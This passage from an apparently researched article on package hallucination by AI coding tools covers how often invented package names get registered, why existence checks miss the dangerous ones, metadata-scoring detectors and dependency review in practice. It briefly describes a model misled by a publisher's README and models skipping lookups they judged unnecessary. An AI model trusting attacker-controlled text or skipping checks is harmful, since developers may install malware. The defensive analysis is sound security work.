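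None of these defences replaces a lookup. Even with retrieval, 18% of the packages recommended in reply to ordinary requests did not exist. A program that looked up every name in the finished answer and removed the missing ones would have cut that figure to zero, whatever the model or prompt. It wouldn't choose suitable replacements, so it could work well alongside retrieval.

### When someone has registered the name

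Churilov measured how often hallucinated names become real packages. Of the 2,282 names that the five models he tested hallucinated in April 2026, people had registered 25 (1.1%) by early November. For 24 of them, the median time to registration was about three months.

At least one of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one of those wrote in its description that they were reserving the name. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, so the number of attacks could be from 1 to 23. Security researchers also register such names, as Lanyado and Eriksen did.

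Churilov accidentally left his list of the names hallucinated by all five models public for six months before he noticed, which let him test whether publishing such names encourages people to register them. In the main comparison, people registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 similar names that he had never published. This is only weak evidence that publishing names doesn't encourage registration, because a study of this size could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

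At the 1% registration rate Churilov found, most hallucinated package names are harmless because they fail to install, but an existence check catches only those. In the opening section's illustration, a generator mentions 40 fake packages, of which an average of 0.4 would be registered. The check removes the other 39.6 and passes the 0.4 that could contain an attack. It therefore misses 1% of all the fakes but 100% of the dangerous ones.

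The opening section's calculation assumed that attackers are no more likely to register the names a checker misses than the names it catches. That can't be true here, because an existence check misses a fake name when someone has registered it. Suppose again that people install 30% of unchecked names and 60% of endorsed ones. With no check, they install 0.12 registered fakes on average. If they treat a successful lookup as an endorsement, they install 0.24, so the check doubles the number of installs that could do harm, though both numbers are small.

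The doubling occurs only if people treat a successful lookup as an endorsement. Park warns that PyPI lookups can create a false sense of security, which would allow this amplification.

The calculation also assumes that the lookup happens just before installation. A lookup when the model first writes the name is more valuable, because most names that people later register are still unregistered then. For `react-codeshift`, that lookup would have happened in October, three months before Eriksen registered the name. Tools should therefore record names that fail a lookup, because a name that didn't exist when a model suggested it but exists a few months later is suspicious.

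Models also suggest package names that hosted malware until the registries removed it. Churilov found at least 23 of them. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders, so a simple existence check passes them. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone, so the same check rejects them. A developer would not learn about the malware from either result.

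A package name can pass an existence check and still be wrong, even when no attacker is involved. For example, a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF bank statements could use `tabula-py`. Code imports that package as `tabula`, so a model might easily suggest `pip install tabula`. A package with that name exists on PyPI, but it isn't the PDF tool. Only a check that compares the package with the task would catch the error.

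### What a fuller check adds

A fuller check looks at the package itself and its history. Each kind of evidence can reveal some bad packages, but each has gaps:

| What the check examines | Warning sign | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Age and releases | A recent package with a single release | A package whose attacker registered it early and waited |
| Publisher | No author details, or an unfamiliar account | A publisher with a convincing false identity |
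| Downloads | Very few, especially beside a similar name with millions | A package with inflated download counts |
| Malware records | An entry in a database such as OSV | Malware that nobody has reported yet |
| Code | Functions that steal passwords or contact unknown servers | A harmless package that depends on a malicious one |

The first three are quick to check but can't prove that a package is malicious, since every legitimate package also starts out new and little used. Code analysis provides more direct evidence, but it has to cover the package's dependencies too, because the PromptMink bait packages contained no malicious code of their own. Hillah and colleagues' detector would miss malicious code in a dependency, because it examines only the packages that the code imports directly.

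Their detector checks whether a package exists and also scores what PyPI publishes about it. For a package registered within the past 180 days, it assigns a probability of 0.40 if there has been only one release, 0.30 if the author field is empty and 0.25 if the description is missing or one word long. If several of these apply, it uses the highest probability instead of adding or multiplying them, because they all depend on the package being new and so aren't independent evidence.

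These probabilities are the researchers' own judgement, not measurements, so they designed the detector to revise them. The score for an empty author field starts at 3/10. After people have reviewed some of the flagged packages, it becomes:

(3 + real problems found) / (10 + packages reviewed)

One false alarm lowers the score to 3/11, or 0.27. Twenty false alarms with no real problem lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. The starting guess therefore matters less as evidence accumulates.

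In the test with obscure and invented libraries, the extra check flagged ten code samples that the existence check had passed. Each sample used one of two recently registered packages with no author details. The prompts had mentioned both packages by name, and all six models used one while four used the other. Neither package had a malware record in OSV.

Hillah and colleagues say that both packages may be honest new projects rather than malicious ones. The result shows that a fuller check can flag packages that an existence check passes, but not that it catches attacks, because the researchers knew of no attack among the flagged packages.

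The best response to a score of 0.30 depends on the setting. A tool that blocks only packages scoring above 0.5 would allow both. The researchers suggest sending packages that score above 0.20 to a person for review and automatically blocking only those above 0.90. An unsupervised agent has nobody to ask, so its owner might prefer a lower threshold for blocking, even though this would also block some useful new packages.

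A language model can still help once it has this information. It could compare a package's description with the task and identify `tabula` as the wrong package, or explain suspicious code to a developer. But if it has only the publisher's README, it can be misled in the same way as the search summary that recommended `@async-mutex/mutex`. The age, download count and scan results must come from a source the publisher doesn't control.

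### Dependency checks in use

Some companies already combine automatic checks with AI review. The vendor Socket claims to have automated 95% of Anthropic's dependency reviews. That figure measures how much work people no longer do, not how many bad packages the system catches. Whether the automation is safe depends on how many harmful packages are among the automated reviews, which the figure doesn't show.

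Anthropic's own account describes a combination of fixed rules and AI review, which suits the problem. A fixed rule can look up every package and reject any with a malware record, whereas Cursor's models skipped searches they judged unnecessary. The AI reviewer can then assess what a rule can't easily express, such as whether the package suits the task.

AI systems are also starting to repair existing dependencies. GitHub's Dependabot tool finds dependencies with known security problems, and in 2026 GitHub announced that developers can assign its alerts to coding agents. The alert gives the agent information from outside the model, so the agent doesn't have to notice the problem itself.

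The agent still has to choose the fix. A model's training data doesn't include versions released after it was trained, so the agent needs the registry's current list of versions to recommend an upgrade reliably. If the agent replaces the package instead, the alert about the old package isn't evidence about the new one, so the replacement needs the same checks as any other package a model suggests.
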